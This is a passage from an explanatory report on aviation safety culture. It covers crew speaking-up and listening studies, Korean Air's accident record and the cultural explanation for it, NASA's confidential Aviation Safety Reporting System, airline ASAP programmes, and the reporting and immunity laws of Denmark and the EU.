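The main reasons for staying silent were fear of damaging a relationship, fear of punishment, and operational pressure such as a tight schedule. CRM most directly addresses the fear of damaging a relationship, since it teaches captains to invite criticism and juniors to phrase it well. A promise of fair treatment from the airline would do more to reduce the fear of punishment. Bienefeld and Grote also found that the obstacles differed between groups, so a course that suits first officers may not address the reasons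 pursers stay silent.

All the respondents worked for one large European airline, which contacted them by company e-mail, according to HuffPost. People who had stayed silent at a bad moment may have been more eager to answer, or more reluctant to admit it to their employer. An uncomfortable silence is also probably easier to remember than a routine remark that the captain accepted. So half is a rough figure, but it came from an industry that had been teaching assertiveness for thirty years.

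### What the cockpit recordings show

Cockpit voice recorders capture what crews said without relying on memory. *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2021) draws on 172 transcripts of accidents between 1962 and 2018, involving airlines from 42 countries. Research assistants marked each remark in which a crew member raised a hazard or expressed concern. They then scored whether, over the next three turns of conversation, the remark was rejected, ignored, accepted in words, or acted on immediately.

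Somebody raised a concern in all but two of the accidents, one of which was the bombing of Air India 182. On average, about one remark in seven raised a concern. Noort and colleagues conclude that researchers should not assume accidents come from a failure to speak up, and should pay more attention to whether anyone listens.

This finding can be consistent with the survey because the two studies count different things. Bienefeld and Grote measured how often people with a concern voiced it. Noort and colleagues used recordings, which can't capture unspoken concerns, and checked whether anyone voiced any concern at any point. If a first officer mentioned three hazards but not the fourth, which caused the crash, the flight would still count as one on which the crew spoke up.

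The definition of speaking up is also broad. It covers a co-pilot's remark "lot of birds here", made too late to avoid them, and an exchange on United 173 in which the first officer says "We can't make anything" and the captain tells him to declare an emergency. The coders scored the captain's reply as immediate action, but the engines were already flaming out. The finding that crews nearly always speak up is therefore compatible with the older worry that they often do it too late or too weakly.

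The results on listening are more original. In 82 accidents, colleagues responded favourably to every concern, but the aircraft still crashed. Sometimes the crew could do nothing about the fault, as when ice from the wings destroyed the engines of a Scandinavian airliner. In 33 accidents, colleagues repeatedly ignored or rejected concerns. On a Kalitta cargo flight, the flight engineer warned twice that the airspeed was low while the rest of the crew were searching for a strobe light that marked the approach. The captain asked where the light was, and the aircraft stalled. He was concentrating on finding it and does not seem to have been defending his authority. A first officer can't overcome that kind of distraction just by having the courage to speak.

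Crews that listened poorly tended to speak up less, particularly the junior members, and their aircraft tended to suffer greater damage. Both relationships were weak, with listening accounting for around 4% or 5% of the variation in each. It is also unclear from the data which came first, since a crew in a hopeless situation may have no time to answer one another.

Noort and colleagues found that the share of remarks raising a concern fell after CRM arrived, which they date to about 1981, although they had expected crews to speak up more. They suggest that captains had begun to listen the first time, so nobody had to repeat a warning, or that crews who spoke up well avoided accidents and dropped out of the data. Another possibility is that later transcripts are longer and contain more ordinary conversation. The paper also reports that listening improved over the same period, and that captains'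 concerns were received better than juniors'. But the test statistics printed for these two results would ordinarily correspond to p-values of about 0.2 and 0.25, far above the tiny ones printed beside them, so neither result should be given much weight until somebody rechecks the figures.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from flights that ended badly. To learn whether listening prevents accidents, researchers also need flights on which a crew got into trouble and recovered. Airlines guard those recordings closely, but newer work has begun to include less serious events. *Safety listening in high-risk situations* (Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie, 2025) analysed 45 transcripts from crashes and near misses. It argues that when colleagues engage with a concern, the crew can build a shared and accurate picture of the danger. Pandolfo's doctoral thesis, *Safety listening* (2025), tested the idea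 on 412 incidents. It found that listening helped crews regain an accurate picture after they had lost it, and that regaining it was associated with less severe outcomes. However, crews may also find it easier to listen well when an incident is less severe to begin with.

Pandolfo and colleagues also built a tool for scoring how people respond to safety concerns in real conversations. The London School of Economics, where they work, suggests using it before and after training. That would fill a gap, because most evaluations of CRM have measured whether juniors speak up and few have scored the captain's reply.

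### Korean Air's crashes and reforms

Korean Air is the best-known case of an airline that went from a very bad safety record to a good one. In *Outliers* (2008), the journalist Malcolm Gladwell put its loss rate for 1988–1998 at 4.79 aircraft per million departures, compared with 0.27 for United.

On August 6, 1997, Korean Air Flight 801, a Boeing 747, was approaching Guam at night in rain. The radio beam that guides aircraft down to the runway was out of service, so the crew had to descend in steps, levelling out at published heights. The captain descended too early and hit a hill about three miles short of the runway, killing 228 of the 254 people aboard. About six seconds before impact, the first officer called for the crew to abandon the landing. The flight engineer did too, and the captain agreed, but it was too late. The NTSB blamed the captain's poor briefing and execution of the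 approach, and the failure of the other two to monitor and cross-check him. It cited the captain's fatigue and the airline's inadequate training as contributing factors.

In April 1999 the airline lost a cargo aircraft at Shanghai. Chinese controllers, who give heights in metres, had cleared the flight to 1,500 metres, but the first officer told the captain the clearance was 1,500 feet. The captain believed he was about 3,000 feet too high, pushed the nose down sharply and lost control. Three crew members and five people on the ground died.

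A second cargo aircraft crashed on December 22, 1999, less than a minute after leaving London Stansted in the dark, killing all four people aboard. The captain's attitude indicator, the instrument that shows whether the wings are level, had failed and did not show that the aircraft was banking. He kept rolling it left until it was almost on its side. A warning horn sounded because the two pilots' instruments showed different readings, and the flight engineer called out the bank, but the first officer said nothing, although his own instrument was working.

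Delta Air Lines suspended its partnership with Korean Air after the Shanghai crash. Korean Air opened its flight operations to outside auditors, and in 2000 it hired a Delta executive, David Greenberg, to run flight operations. The public learned of the auditors' findings mainly through the press, so outsiders can't easily tell how much weight the auditors gave to hierarchy and how much to training. The reforms covered both. A Boeing subsidiary took over much of the pilot training, managers promoted pilots more on ability and less on seniority and military connections, and Greenberg insisted on better English.

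Korean Air then went a quarter of a century without a fatal accident. It wrote off an Airbus that ran off a runway at Cebu in the Philippines in 2022, but everyone survived. At its old loss rate, an airline making just 100,000 flights a year would expect to lose about twelve aircraft in that time. The improvement is therefore real, but its cause is much less certain because the airline changed so many things at once.

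### The argument over national culture

One explanation for the crashes is that Korean co-pilots found it harder to correct a captain than other co-pilots did. It rests on power distance, the degree to which members of a society accept inequality between superiors and subordinates. Geert Hofstede scored countries on it, and Helmreich, Ashleigh Merritt and other colleagues applied his work to pilots. They argued that in high-scoring cultures a junior may see questioning the captain as disrespectful, so an American course in assertiveness may have no effect. American CRM courses had worked poorly abroad, and some airlines, such as Malaysia's, responded by adapting the training to their own culture.

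Gladwell went further, arguing that Korean Air's junior crew only hinted at dangers they should have warned about, and that captains missed the hints. On the Guam recording, the flight engineer says the weather radar has helped them a lot, which Gladwell reads as a veiled warning about the weather. Helmreich and Merritt's surveys of pilots ranked South Korea second in the world for power distance, behind Brazil. In Gladwell's account, Greenberg's insistence on English mattered because it freed pilots from the fine distinctions of rank built into Korean speech.

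The recordings offer some support for the general idea. Noort and colleagues used Hofstede's power distance score for each airline's country and found that where the score was higher, junior crew raised fewer concerns and captains raised more. Captains in those countries were no worse at listening, so the difference seemed to be whether juniors spoke up. The changes that followed the introduction of CRM appeared only in countries with low power distance.

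But the effect was small. A 50-point rise in power distance, about half the scale, cut by a third the odds that a junior crew member's remark would raise a concern. Hofstede gives South Korea a score of 60 and the United States 40, and a 20-point gap implies odds about 15% lower. It would be surprising if a difference of that size explained a loss rate nearly eighteen times United's, although how often juniors raise concerns is a different measure from the risk of a crash. France scores 68 and Singapore 74, yet people rarely use power distance to explain the safety records of Air France or Singapore Airlines. A national score is also a poor guide to how two particular people in a cockpit will behave, and they may not come from the airline's country.

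Critics also object to Gladwell's reading of the Guam recording. The blogger Ask a Korean argued in 2013 that Gladwell had quoted it selectively and had found deference in ordinary remarks. The flight engineer was 57 and the captain 42, so not all norms of seniority favoured the captain, and the first officer used plain words when he finally spoke.

Training and equipment can explain much of what happened without reference to national character. The NTSB found that Korean Air's simulator sessions had given crews little variety in approaches without the guiding beam. In the one they practised, the radio beacon that measures distance was at the airport, whereas Guam's was on a hill more than three miles short of the runway. The FAA had also altered a system at Guam that should have alerted the controller to a dangerously low aircraft, depriving the crew of about a minute's warning. Before the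 Stansted flight, mechanics had tried and failed to repair the captain's instrument. South Korea's regulator was weak too. In 2001 the FAA downgraded the country's rating for safety oversight, then restored it four months later after the government made changes.

Junior crew did not stay silent in all three crashes. Stansted fits the cultural explanation best, because the first officer had a working instrument but let the captain roll the aircraft over. At Guam, the junior crew challenged the captain clearly but too late. At Shanghai, the first officer gave the captain a wrong correction, and the captain followed it at once.

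Hierarchy probably made some of these errors harder to catch, as it did over Portland, but there is weaker evidence that Korean culture explains them. Cross-country comparisons have linked power distance to accident rates, but countries with high power distance also differ from others in wealth, airports and regulators. Culture doesn't always work against CRM, either. Helmreich and colleagues thought that Korean pilots might accept it more readily than Americans if airlines wrote it as required procedure, because Korean culture favours clear rules. After 2000, most of Korean Air's pilots were still Korean and had grown up with the same manners as before, but the airline had changed how it trained, promoted and supervised them.

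## NASA's confidential reporting system

Crew resource management can help only the crew on board. When pilots survive a mistake, crews at other airlines can learn from it only if somebody tells them, and until the mid-1970s the United States had no regular way to do that. A 1974 crash that repeated another airline's near miss led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

### A warning that stayed inside United

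On December 1, 1974, strong crosswinds stopped landings at Washington National Airport, and TWA Flight 514, a Boeing 727, diverted to Dulles. It was at 7,000 feet and 44 nautical miles from the airport when a controller cleared it for the approach without giving a minimum altitude. The captain took this as permission to descend at once to 1,800 feet, an altitude that was safe only much closer to the airport. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975), he noticed during the descent that the chart gave a minimum of 3,400 feet as far as a point called Round Hill. He discussed it with his crew and decided that the clearance still let them go lower. The aircraft hit Mount Weather at about 1,670 feet, killing all 92 people aboard.

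Pilots and controllers understood the words "cleared for the approach" differently. The captain of Flight 514 thought a controller watching him on radar would give that clearance without an altitude limit only if it was safe to descend. The controllers thought the flight was doing its own navigation, so its crew was responsible for staying clear of high ground.

Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach. They descended to 1,800 feet about 25 miles out, landed safely, and realized their mistake only when they looked at the chart again afterwards. They reported it through a programme United had started that January, which let pilots report incidents without giving their names and without fear of punishment. The airline investigated, spoke to FAA staff at the Dulles tower and sent its own pilots a notice reminding them, among other things, that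 "cleared for approach" generally left the crew responsible for their own altitude. The TWA captain believed the opposite, so the notice might well have saved his flight if he had received it, although he had also seen the correct altitude on the chart and persuaded himself that it didn't apply.

As NASA's histories of the system, such as *ASRS*, stress, United had no means of passing its warning to other airlines. But the FAA had also received warnings directly. In July 1970 TWA itself wrote to the agency that confusion over such clearances was potentially disastrous, and the US Air Force raised the same problem. That December the FAA issued a notice telling controllers to guard against misinterpretation, but cancelled it six months later. The NTSB found that the FAA had contributed to the crash by failing to resolve a problem it had known about for several years. A national reporting system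 could have carried United's warning to TWA's pilots, but it could not have made the FAA act on the warnings it already had.

### Why the FAA handed the job to NASA

Witnesses at the NTSB's hearing said people did not report unsafe conditions because they feared punishment, and asked the FAA to offer immunity to those who did. The FAA had a program running by May 1975. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975), a pilot had five days to report an incident. A timely report protected everyone involved in a violation, including those who had not filed, unless the case involved an accident, a crime, recklessness, gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

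Those terms were in some ways more generous than today's, but the reports went to FAA headquarters. A pilot had to send a signed account of a violation to the agency that could suspend the pilot's certificate. The form had a box for requesting anonymity, but only "to the extent permitted by law". William Reynard, who later directed ASRS, recalled in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that people in aviation soon made their misgivings obvious.

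The FAA then asked NASA, which had no power over pilots, to receive the reports instead. NASA's researchers also wanted first-hand accounts of human error. The two agencies signed an agreement in August 1975, and ASRS opened on April 15, 1976. It received 1,464 reports in its first quarter (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976, *NASA aviation safety reporting system*).

### What happens to a report

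Suppose an airline's first officer sets the wrong altitude in the autopilot, and the aircraft climbs 600 feet too high before the captain notices. No other aircraft is near. The first officer can file a report on the ASRS website or mail a paper form. The form has an identification strip at the top for the pilot's name, address and telephone numbers, and the date and type of event. The rest of the form has questions about the aircraft, weather and airspace, followed by a space for the pilot to describe what happened.

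NASA stamps the strip with the date and time and later returns it as a receipt. The pilot should keep it as the proof needed to claim immunity.

Many of the programme's analysts are retired or experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics. Two of them screen the report, looking first for accidents and crimes, which the programme doesn't cover. They then look for anything urgent and group the report with any others about the same event, such as one from the captain. Hooey (2021), in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System*, gave the screening time as three days. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, with figures to the end of 2023, gives analysts five working days, perhaps because they had many more reports to read by then.

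NASA keeps a basic classification of every report but analyses only some in detail. An analyst working on the altitude error might call the first officer to ask how the wrong number got into the autopilot and why neither pilot caught it sooner. To allow for these calls, NASA doesn't remove the pilot's name immediately. The analyst may not check the story with anyone else, including the captain, the airline or the controller.

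When the analyst has finished, NASA returns the strip without keeping a copy. Staff remove names, airlines and flight numbers from the account and make the date and time less precise. They code what happened and why, including how the crew recovered, and a second person checks the coding. NASA then adds the account to a database that anyone can search and destroys the original.

If the report points to a hazard that someone could fix, NASA also sends an alert to whoever is responsible. An ordinary slip with the autopilot probably wouldn't lead to one, but a confusing altitude on a published chart might. In February 2026, NASA received 8,846 reports and sent 36 alerts. The first officer's story is more likely to appear in *Callback*, a monthly newsletter that reprints pilots' accounts around a theme. Reynard thought such feedback was essential because people stop reporting if they see no results.

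Most reports now reach NASA through airlines' own reporting programmes. Of the roughly 126,000 reports a year that NASA expected in 2025, airlines forwarded about 107,000, or 85%, and only 240 came on paper.

### Immunity and confidentiality

Pilots who file a report get two kinds of protection. Confidentiality limits what the FAA can learn from the report, and limited immunity reduces the penalty if the FAA learns of a violation in some other way.

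The FAA last revised the immunity terms in April 2021. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency may still find that a person broke the rules, but it will impose neither a civil penalty (a fine) nor a certificate suspension if the case meets all four of these conditions:

1. The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
2. It did not involve a criminal offence, an accident, or an action under section 44709 of the federal transport code that discloses a lack of qualification or competency.
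3. No FAA enforcement action has found that the person violated aviation law or regulations in the five years before the event.
4. The person proves that they completed a written report and delivered or mailed it to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they became aware of it or should have been aware of it.

The last part of the fourth condition helps pilots who don't learn of an error until the FAA contacts them. The FAA added this part in an earlier revision, as the aviation lawyer Talbot Martin explained to pilots at the time. A separate programme covers air traffic controllers.

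In the example above, a controller might notice on radar that the aircraft is too high and report it. The FAA can open a case without seeing the first officer's account. If it finds a violation, the first officer can produce the stamped strip and avoid the penalty, though the finding stands. The finding also counts as a prior violation for the next five years, so a pilot can normally rely on the waiver only once in that time. A pilot may file any number of reports.

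If the first officer had deliberately ignored the assigned altitude, the waiver would not apply, and the FAA could use the radar record to impose a penalty. It still could not use the report, because a federal regulation bars the agency from using ASRS reports, or information derived from them, in enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes. The FAA also promises not to ask NASA for anything that would identify the people involved. When a report concerns an accident or a crime, the reporter loses both protections. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, with the names still on them.

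The FAA states that nobody has breached the system's confidentiality since NASA took charge of it. The waiver of penalties was broader when NASA's scheme opened in 1976, but the FAA tightened it on July 1, 1979, after some controversy. Reynard believed that keeping the broader waiver would eventually have ended the programme, because the FAA also had to enforce its rules. He thought a reporting system might manage without waiving penalties, but could not succeed if the regulator was free to use the reports as evidence. The ban on using reports also has the stronger legal status. It is a regulation, while the waiver is FAA policy, published in a circular without the force of law.

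### Growth, money and staff

ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days. The number has since grown greatly, according to NASA's briefings and its latest estimate.

| Year | Reports received |
|---|---|
| 2007 | 45,603 |
| 2013 | 80,840 |
| 2016 | 91,970 |
| 2019 | 107,879 |
| 2020 | 65,656 |
| 2023 | 106,087 |
| 2025 (estimate) | 126,000 |

ASRS received an average of 11,000 reports a month during 2025, according to the aviation news service AIN (2025). By April 2026, when ASRS turned fifty, the total had passed 2.3 million, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). The 8,846 reports in February 2026 were well below the previous year's average, but one short winter month is weak evidence of a trend.

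The system is cheap. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, which the agency sent to the White House budget office in September 2025, puts the contract for processing reports at about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 per report. Labour accounts for $2.84 million of that. The FAA pays for most of the programme, and NASA pays for its director.

NASA gave the size of its analyst staff in its briefing as more than 600 years of combined experience. Hooey gave the senior analysts over 30 years each, so there may be around twenty analysts in all. The labour budget would pay for about that many people at $142,000 each, including overheads. If twenty analysts shared the work and two read each report, each analyst would have to screen about fifty reports per working day. This rough estimate helps explain why only some reports get detailed analysis.

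In 2025, NASA had to renew its permission to collect the reports, and in May it asked for public comments. In *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association encouraged its members to respond. NASA received 640 comments, overwhelmingly in support. Some people asked for a form that works better on a phone, which NASA and the FAA are considering if resources allow. One commenter suggested using large language models to summarize the reports, and another warned that automated processing would harm safety if it could not guarantee anonymity.

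### Why report counts are not event rates

The table above does not reliably measure danger, because a rise can mean either more events or more willingness to report them, as with incident reports filed after a CRM course.

Reports to NASA can double even when crews make no more errors than before. In a hypothetical group of airlines, crews fly through their assigned altitude 1,000 times every year. They report 100 of these errors in the first year and 200 in the second, after the airlines put the reporting form on every pilot's tablet. An analyst who had only the reports could not distinguish this from a real doubling, in which crews made 2,000 errors and still reported one in ten. NASA would also have received 200 reports if better training had cut the errors to 800 and crews had reported a quarter of them.

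Reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) doubled between 2007 and 2016, while the risk of dying on a commercial flight continued to fall. The increase is more likely to have come from more airlines forwarding their internal reports than from twice as many mistakes. Reports fell by 39% in 2020, but the pandemic had grounded much of the world's fleet, so the drop doesn't mean that each flight was safer.

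In 2025, the reporting programmes that the Air Charter Safety Foundation runs for charter operators showed fewer regulatory violations. AIN reported that the foundation suggested two possible explanations, that operators were complying better or that employees were reporting less. AIN thought the second could be more likely, because ASRS was still receiving a large number of reports.

People also choose whether to report, and some groups do so far more than others. In February 2026 airline and air-taxi pilots filed 4,695 reports and mechanics filed 260, a ratio of 18 to 1. *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* (Connell, 2017) gives labour figures from around 2011, when there were only about three times as many working commercial pilots as aircraft mechanics. Even allowing for the age of those figures, pilots report several times as often per person. This doesn't show that pilots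 make more mistakes, because a pilot usually discovers an altitude error within minutes, while a mechanic who fits a part wrongly may never find out.

Immunity distorts the sample in another way. A pilot who knows that a controller saw an error has a stronger reason to file within ten days than a pilot whose error went unobserved, so the database probably contains too many of the violations that someone else could detect. A pilot worried about a penalty may also play down their own part in the error. The FAA says that such defensive reporting is becoming the exception as people gain confidence in the system, but it gives no figures.

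Honest reporters can also be wrong. The FAA notes that even senior pilots often misjudge how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence, as flight recorders later show. NASA does not verify the reports, and its analysts would have little chance of doing so while keeping the reporter's identity secret.

For these reasons, the FAA advises against using the database to estimate how common events are or whether they are increasing. Counts can still establish a minimum. If 200 crews accurately report separate altitude errors, at least 200 occurred, which may be enough to justify an investigation. The accounts themselves are more valuable. Hooey quotes Charles Billings, one of the system's founders, who thought the benefit came from studying the stories carefully rather than counting events. A single pilot who explains why a runway sign is misleading gives the airport enough information to inspect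 it.

### Hazards fixed and alerts ignored

Reports have helped to fix some very concrete problems. In 2023 NASA sent Los Angeles International Airport an alert about confusing taxiway markings. A representative replied that a painted X on a closed area of pavement met the required standards but could be hard to see in bad weather. The representative said the airport would enlarge the X and move it closer to the runway so that pilots didn't mistake the area for one in use.

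Another alert that year concerned a holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while they wait. The published chart for pilots and the controllers' chart showed different directions for the pattern over the same radio beacon. As with Flight 514, a pilot and a controller could each have followed their instructions correctly yet expected the aircraft to be in different places. The FAA confirmed the discrepancy, warned its Chicago control centre and said it should have the charts corrected by October.

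NASA also credits ASRS with contributing to broader changes. These include the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential conversation and tasks during critical stages of a flight, and the renaming of the "pilot not flying" to "pilot monitoring". Many organizations worked on these changes, so it is difficult to say how much the reports contributed.

The best figures on how often an alert leads to a fix come from Connell, who directed ASRS at the time and classified the replies to the 2,100 alerts that NASA sent between 2007 and 2016. There were 887 replies, or 42% of the alerts, although Connell's briefing gives the response rate as 47.6%. In 21% of the replies, the recipient had acted because of the alert, and in another 12% had started to. Recipients disputed the facts in 21% and said they had too little information to act in 13%.

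Connell counted 62% of the replies as positive, but this total includes recipients who had begun to act before the alert arrived, who agreed with the facts but saw no problem, or who could not solve the problem. Recipients reported acting because of an alert in about 290 cases over ten years, or one for every seven alerts. The true figure could be higher, since some recipients may have fixed a problem without replying. In the system's first quarter, NASA received 108 replies to 130 alerts, and recipients were taking action in 70 cases. The categories may not match exactly, but recipients seem to have been much more likely to reply when the system was new.

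NASA can do little when an alert gets no answer, because it cannot order an airport to repaint a sign, a manufacturer to redesign a part or the FAA to rewrite a procedure. One hazard Connell described was that mechanics could easily install the pipes for the Embraer 170's engine fire extinguishers incorrectly, which might leave a crew unable to put out an engine fire. Design features had reduced the danger but not removed it.

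This weakness is partly deliberate. Connell explained in *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* that ASRS does not monitor or demand corrective action, because even a subtle appearance of bias could make people less willing to report. For example, an airline that saw NASA campaigning against it might stop forwarding its pilots' reports. NASA also tells people that ASRS is not a whistleblowing system, so someone who wants a manager or a company held to account has to go elsewhere.

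The arrangement works well when the recipient wants to know about a hazard and can fix it cheaply, as with the paint at Los Angeles. It offers less protection when the recipient already knows about the hazard, as the FAA did before Flight 514. NASA can send the warning again with more reports to support it, but the organization that has so far chosen not to act still decides whether to do so.

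## Airline reporting programmes and the limits on punishment

An airline can still punish a pilot who reports an error to NASA, and NASA cannot make the airline fix the cause. An Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) is meant to address both problems. It is a reporting programme within one company, run under an agreement with the FAA and usually a union, so the organizations that could punish the pilot or fix the cause have all accepted its terms.

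### How an ASAP handles a report

Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020), reports go to an event review committee of a company manager, a union representative and an FAA inspector. The committee can interview the people involved, and it decides by consensus whether to accept the report and what should follow. Consensus means that each member finds the decision acceptable, even if they don't think it is the best one. The members' superiors are not supposed to interfere, because the FAA expects a programme to fail if committee members can't use their own judgement. If the members cannot agree about an apparent violation, the FAA inspector decides whether to accept the report, so the union cannot veto that decision.

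Since 2018, federal law has presumed that a report qualifies unless the committee finds a reason to refuse it. The consequences depend on what the report reveals.

| What the report reveals | Committee's decision | What the FAA can do |
|---|---|---|
| An inadvertent violation | Normally accepts | Nothing, if the reporter completes any training the committee requires |
| A reckless or knowing violation, or one outside the person's job | Refuses | Investigate, starting from basic facts such as the flight number and the apparent violation |
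| An apparent crime, drug or alcohol use, or deliberate falsification | Refuses | Use the whole report as evidence, as the company also can |

Reckless conduct means gross disregard for safety or deliberate indifference to it. The exclusion of knowing violations is much broader, with a narrow exception for pilots who break a rule to deal with an emergency in flight. James Reason would first ask whether the rule was workable. An ASAP committee seems to have less freedom to consider that, so the programme may be unable to protect a mechanic who reports that everyone skips an impossible step, even though managers need to hear about such rules.

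Sometimes the FAA already knows about the error, for example when a controller saw a first officer's altitude error on radar. If the committee accepts the first officer's report, the FAA hands the case to its inspector on the committee and takes no action against the first officer. Before October 2015, it would have sent a warning notice or a letter of correction. The airline may not use the report for discipline either, but it may act on information it obtained independently. The captain needs to file a separate report. The committee can invite the captain to do so, and if no report arrives, it refers the captain's part in the event to the FAA.

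The committee can require a reporter to retrain, but it can only recommend changes to the company's procedures. If the company declines, the programme must record the reason. The committee can still put more pressure on the company than NASA can, because the FAA inspector sees both the recommendation and the refusal.

### What flight recorders add

Reports cover only what someone noticed and chose to share, so many airlines also scan flight recorder data, as British Airways did in the 1990s. The American version is called Flight Operations Quality Assurance, and 57 airlines have such programmes, according to the FAA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026).

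Suppose the recorders show that an airline's crews often descend too steeply toward one runway. Because the airline knows how many approaches its crews flew, it can calculate how often this happens and check later whether a new procedure has helped. But it can't tell from the recorder data why crews do it. A pilot might report that controllers keep aircraft high until late in the approach to avoid other traffic.

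Airlines also pool both kinds of data, without names, in the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing system (ASIAS). An event that looks like bad luck at one airline may turn out to be common at several. Thirteen major airlines took part in 2009, according to *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action* (2009), an audit by the inspector general of the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA. An executive board had to approve each query, and the results went to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team but not to the public. The main pilots' union supports the collection of flight data. Jangelis (2026), the union's safety chair, wrote that the plans airlines must submit to the FAA help build pilots' trust.

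Voluntary reports do not measure danger, even when they are pooled. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *ACSF ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2026) concludes that data from charter operators' programmes can show where risk is concentrated, but not yet how much it has changed.

### Denmark's law of 2001

Denmark weakened its protection for people who reported incidents, then greatly strengthened it. In 1997 the Danish aviation regulator had to release the contents of their reports under the freedom of information law. By 1998 the regulator was receiving half as many reports as in 1996, according to *Learning from Incidents*, a presentation for the regulator (Christensen, 2007).

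Air traffic controllers also feared prosecution. In 2000 the head of their association said on national television that they were not reporting losses of separation, in which aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. Denmark's parliament responded by unanimously passing a law in May 2001 that required controllers, pilots and mechanics to report specified events or face a fine. Those who reported within 72 hours were immune from prosecution and discipline, and breaching their confidentiality was an offence. The law did not protect people in cases of accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), an entry in an online aviation safety library, explains that an employer could still retrain controllers or remove them from duty for lack of competence, but not as a punishment.

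Naviair, which employs Denmark's air traffic controllers, described the results in an appendix to *Establishment of ‘Just Culture’ Principles in ATM Safety Data Reporting and Assessment* (2006), guidance from EUROCONTROL, Europe's air navigation organization. Naviair received 20 reports in the first 24 hours and 980 in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. It warned against comparing the two annual totals, because the new system required controllers to report many more kinds of event. Losses of separation are a fairer comparison, since controllers had to report them under both systems. Two years after the change, those reports had risen from about 15 a year to between 40 and 50. Reports from flight operations increased by more than 75%, according to *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), the Danish regulator's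 paper for an ICAO conference.

Most of the increase probably came from greater willingness to report, since it seems very unlikely that Danish controllers suddenly began to let three times as many aircraft get too close. But the figures can't isolate the effect of immunity. Parliament introduced it together with secrecy and penalties for not reporting, and Naviair briefed its controllers extensively. The 1997 disclosures may also have made the starting point unusually low.

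More reports do not necessarily mean fewer accidents, but some of the Danish reports were clearly useful. Many described aircraft that had entered a runway without permission or nearly done so. The regulator found that the problem mainly involved leisure flights at one airport with a complicated layout, and it began a broad safety campaign in autumn 2002. According to Christensen, there were 52 runway incursions by private aircraft in 2003 and 9 in 2006. The whole system was still receiving about 3,700 reports a year, so a general decline in reporting probably doesn't explain the fall, although private pilots in particular may have reported less.

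### The prosecution after Schiphol

On December 10, 1998, a Delta Air Lines Boeing 767 was accelerating for take-off in low visibility at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport when its pilots saw a tug pulling a Boeing 747 across the runway and stopped in time. Controllers had cleared the take-off after misreading the 747's position and direction on the ground radar, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Rejected Takeoff Prevents Runway Collision After System of ATC Defenses Fails* (2001).

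Three Dutch air traffic controllers were convicted in 2002 but not punished, and safety reports then "tumbled", according to a SKYbrary note by LVNL, the Dutch air traffic control organization. The Netherlands Public Prosecution Service's *Report on the Aviation Symposium* (2024) mentions only two employees, but also says they received no punishment. Julian Moxon reported in FlightGlobal that the prosecution had halved the number of incident reports from controllers, and quoted LVNL's head, Eric Kroese, as saying, "We are still suffering because of it."

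The size of the fall is less certain than its direction. LVNL had a reason to stress the damage because it had opposed the prosecution, arguing that the organization, not its employees, should have been in court. A single percentage also can't show when the decline began or how long it lasted. Still, the Dutch case makes the Danish evidence more convincing. Reports fell in both countries when people became more exposed, and rose in Denmark when they became less exposed. The Dutch court imposed no penalty, so a trial and conviction may be enough to frighten people out of reporting.

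Dutch prosecutors have since become more restrained. Their policy is to prosecute airlines, air traffic control and their employees only when intent or gross negligence has caused an accident, a serious incident, danger or persistent violations.

### When American Airlines lost its programme

American Airlines pioneered ASAP, and other airlines copied it. American's programme ended in October 2008 after 14 years because the company and its pilots' union could not agree on when the airline could punish someone who had filed a report.

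The dispute concerned errors that the airline had also learned about in another way. According to the Office of Inspector General, the two sides could not agree on wording to limit the airline's power to discipline pilots in those cases. The union accused American of using the programme to discipline captains for inadvertent lapses, NBC DFW reported. In April 2008 the airline and the union had extended the old agreement to allow more time for talks, according to ISHN, a workplace safety magazine. They then let it end during wider contract negotiations, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Regrets American Airlines’ Safety Program Demise* (2008). The foundation welcomed the programme's return the following March in *FSF Praises Reinstatement of American Airlines ASAP* (2009).

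Other airlines besides American had this problem. Delta's pilots had left their ASAP in December 2006 because the airline interviewed pilots who had filed reports and gave some of them extra flying tests. A pilot who fails such a test could lose their job, even though a manager may see it as ordinary training. Delta's pilots returned to the programme in January 2009 at the FAA's urging. Pilots at US Airways and Comair also withdrew for a time.

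American's lapse shows how easily negotiated protection can end. Any party can leave an ASAP at any time and for any reason, though under the FAA's current terms people who have already reported keep their protection. Danish controllers did not face this risk, because neither their employer nor their union could withdraw from an act of parliament. The lapse can't show how much protection increases reporting, because without a programme there were no ASAP reports to count.

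### The European rule

The European Union also legislated. A 2003 directive required member states to set up reporting systems, and Regulation 376/2014 replaced it with more detailed rules that have applied since November 2015. The regulation covers "occurrences". The definition, quoted in *Reporting culture*, a page from the Finnish transport regulator Traficom, includes any safety-related event that endangers an aircraft or a person, or could do so if nobody corrects it.

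Pilots, controllers, mechanics and certain other staff must report listed types of occurrence within 72 hours. Their organization normally has another 72 hours to notify the authorities. There must also be a voluntary system for other hazards and for people with no duty to report.

Article 16 forbids employers to penalize staff on the basis of information in a report. It protects colleagues mentioned in the report as well as the person who filed it, whereas an American captain must file a separate ASAP report to be protected. Subject to their national criminal law, member states must also not bring proceedings over unpremeditated or inadvertent violations that they learn of only through a report.

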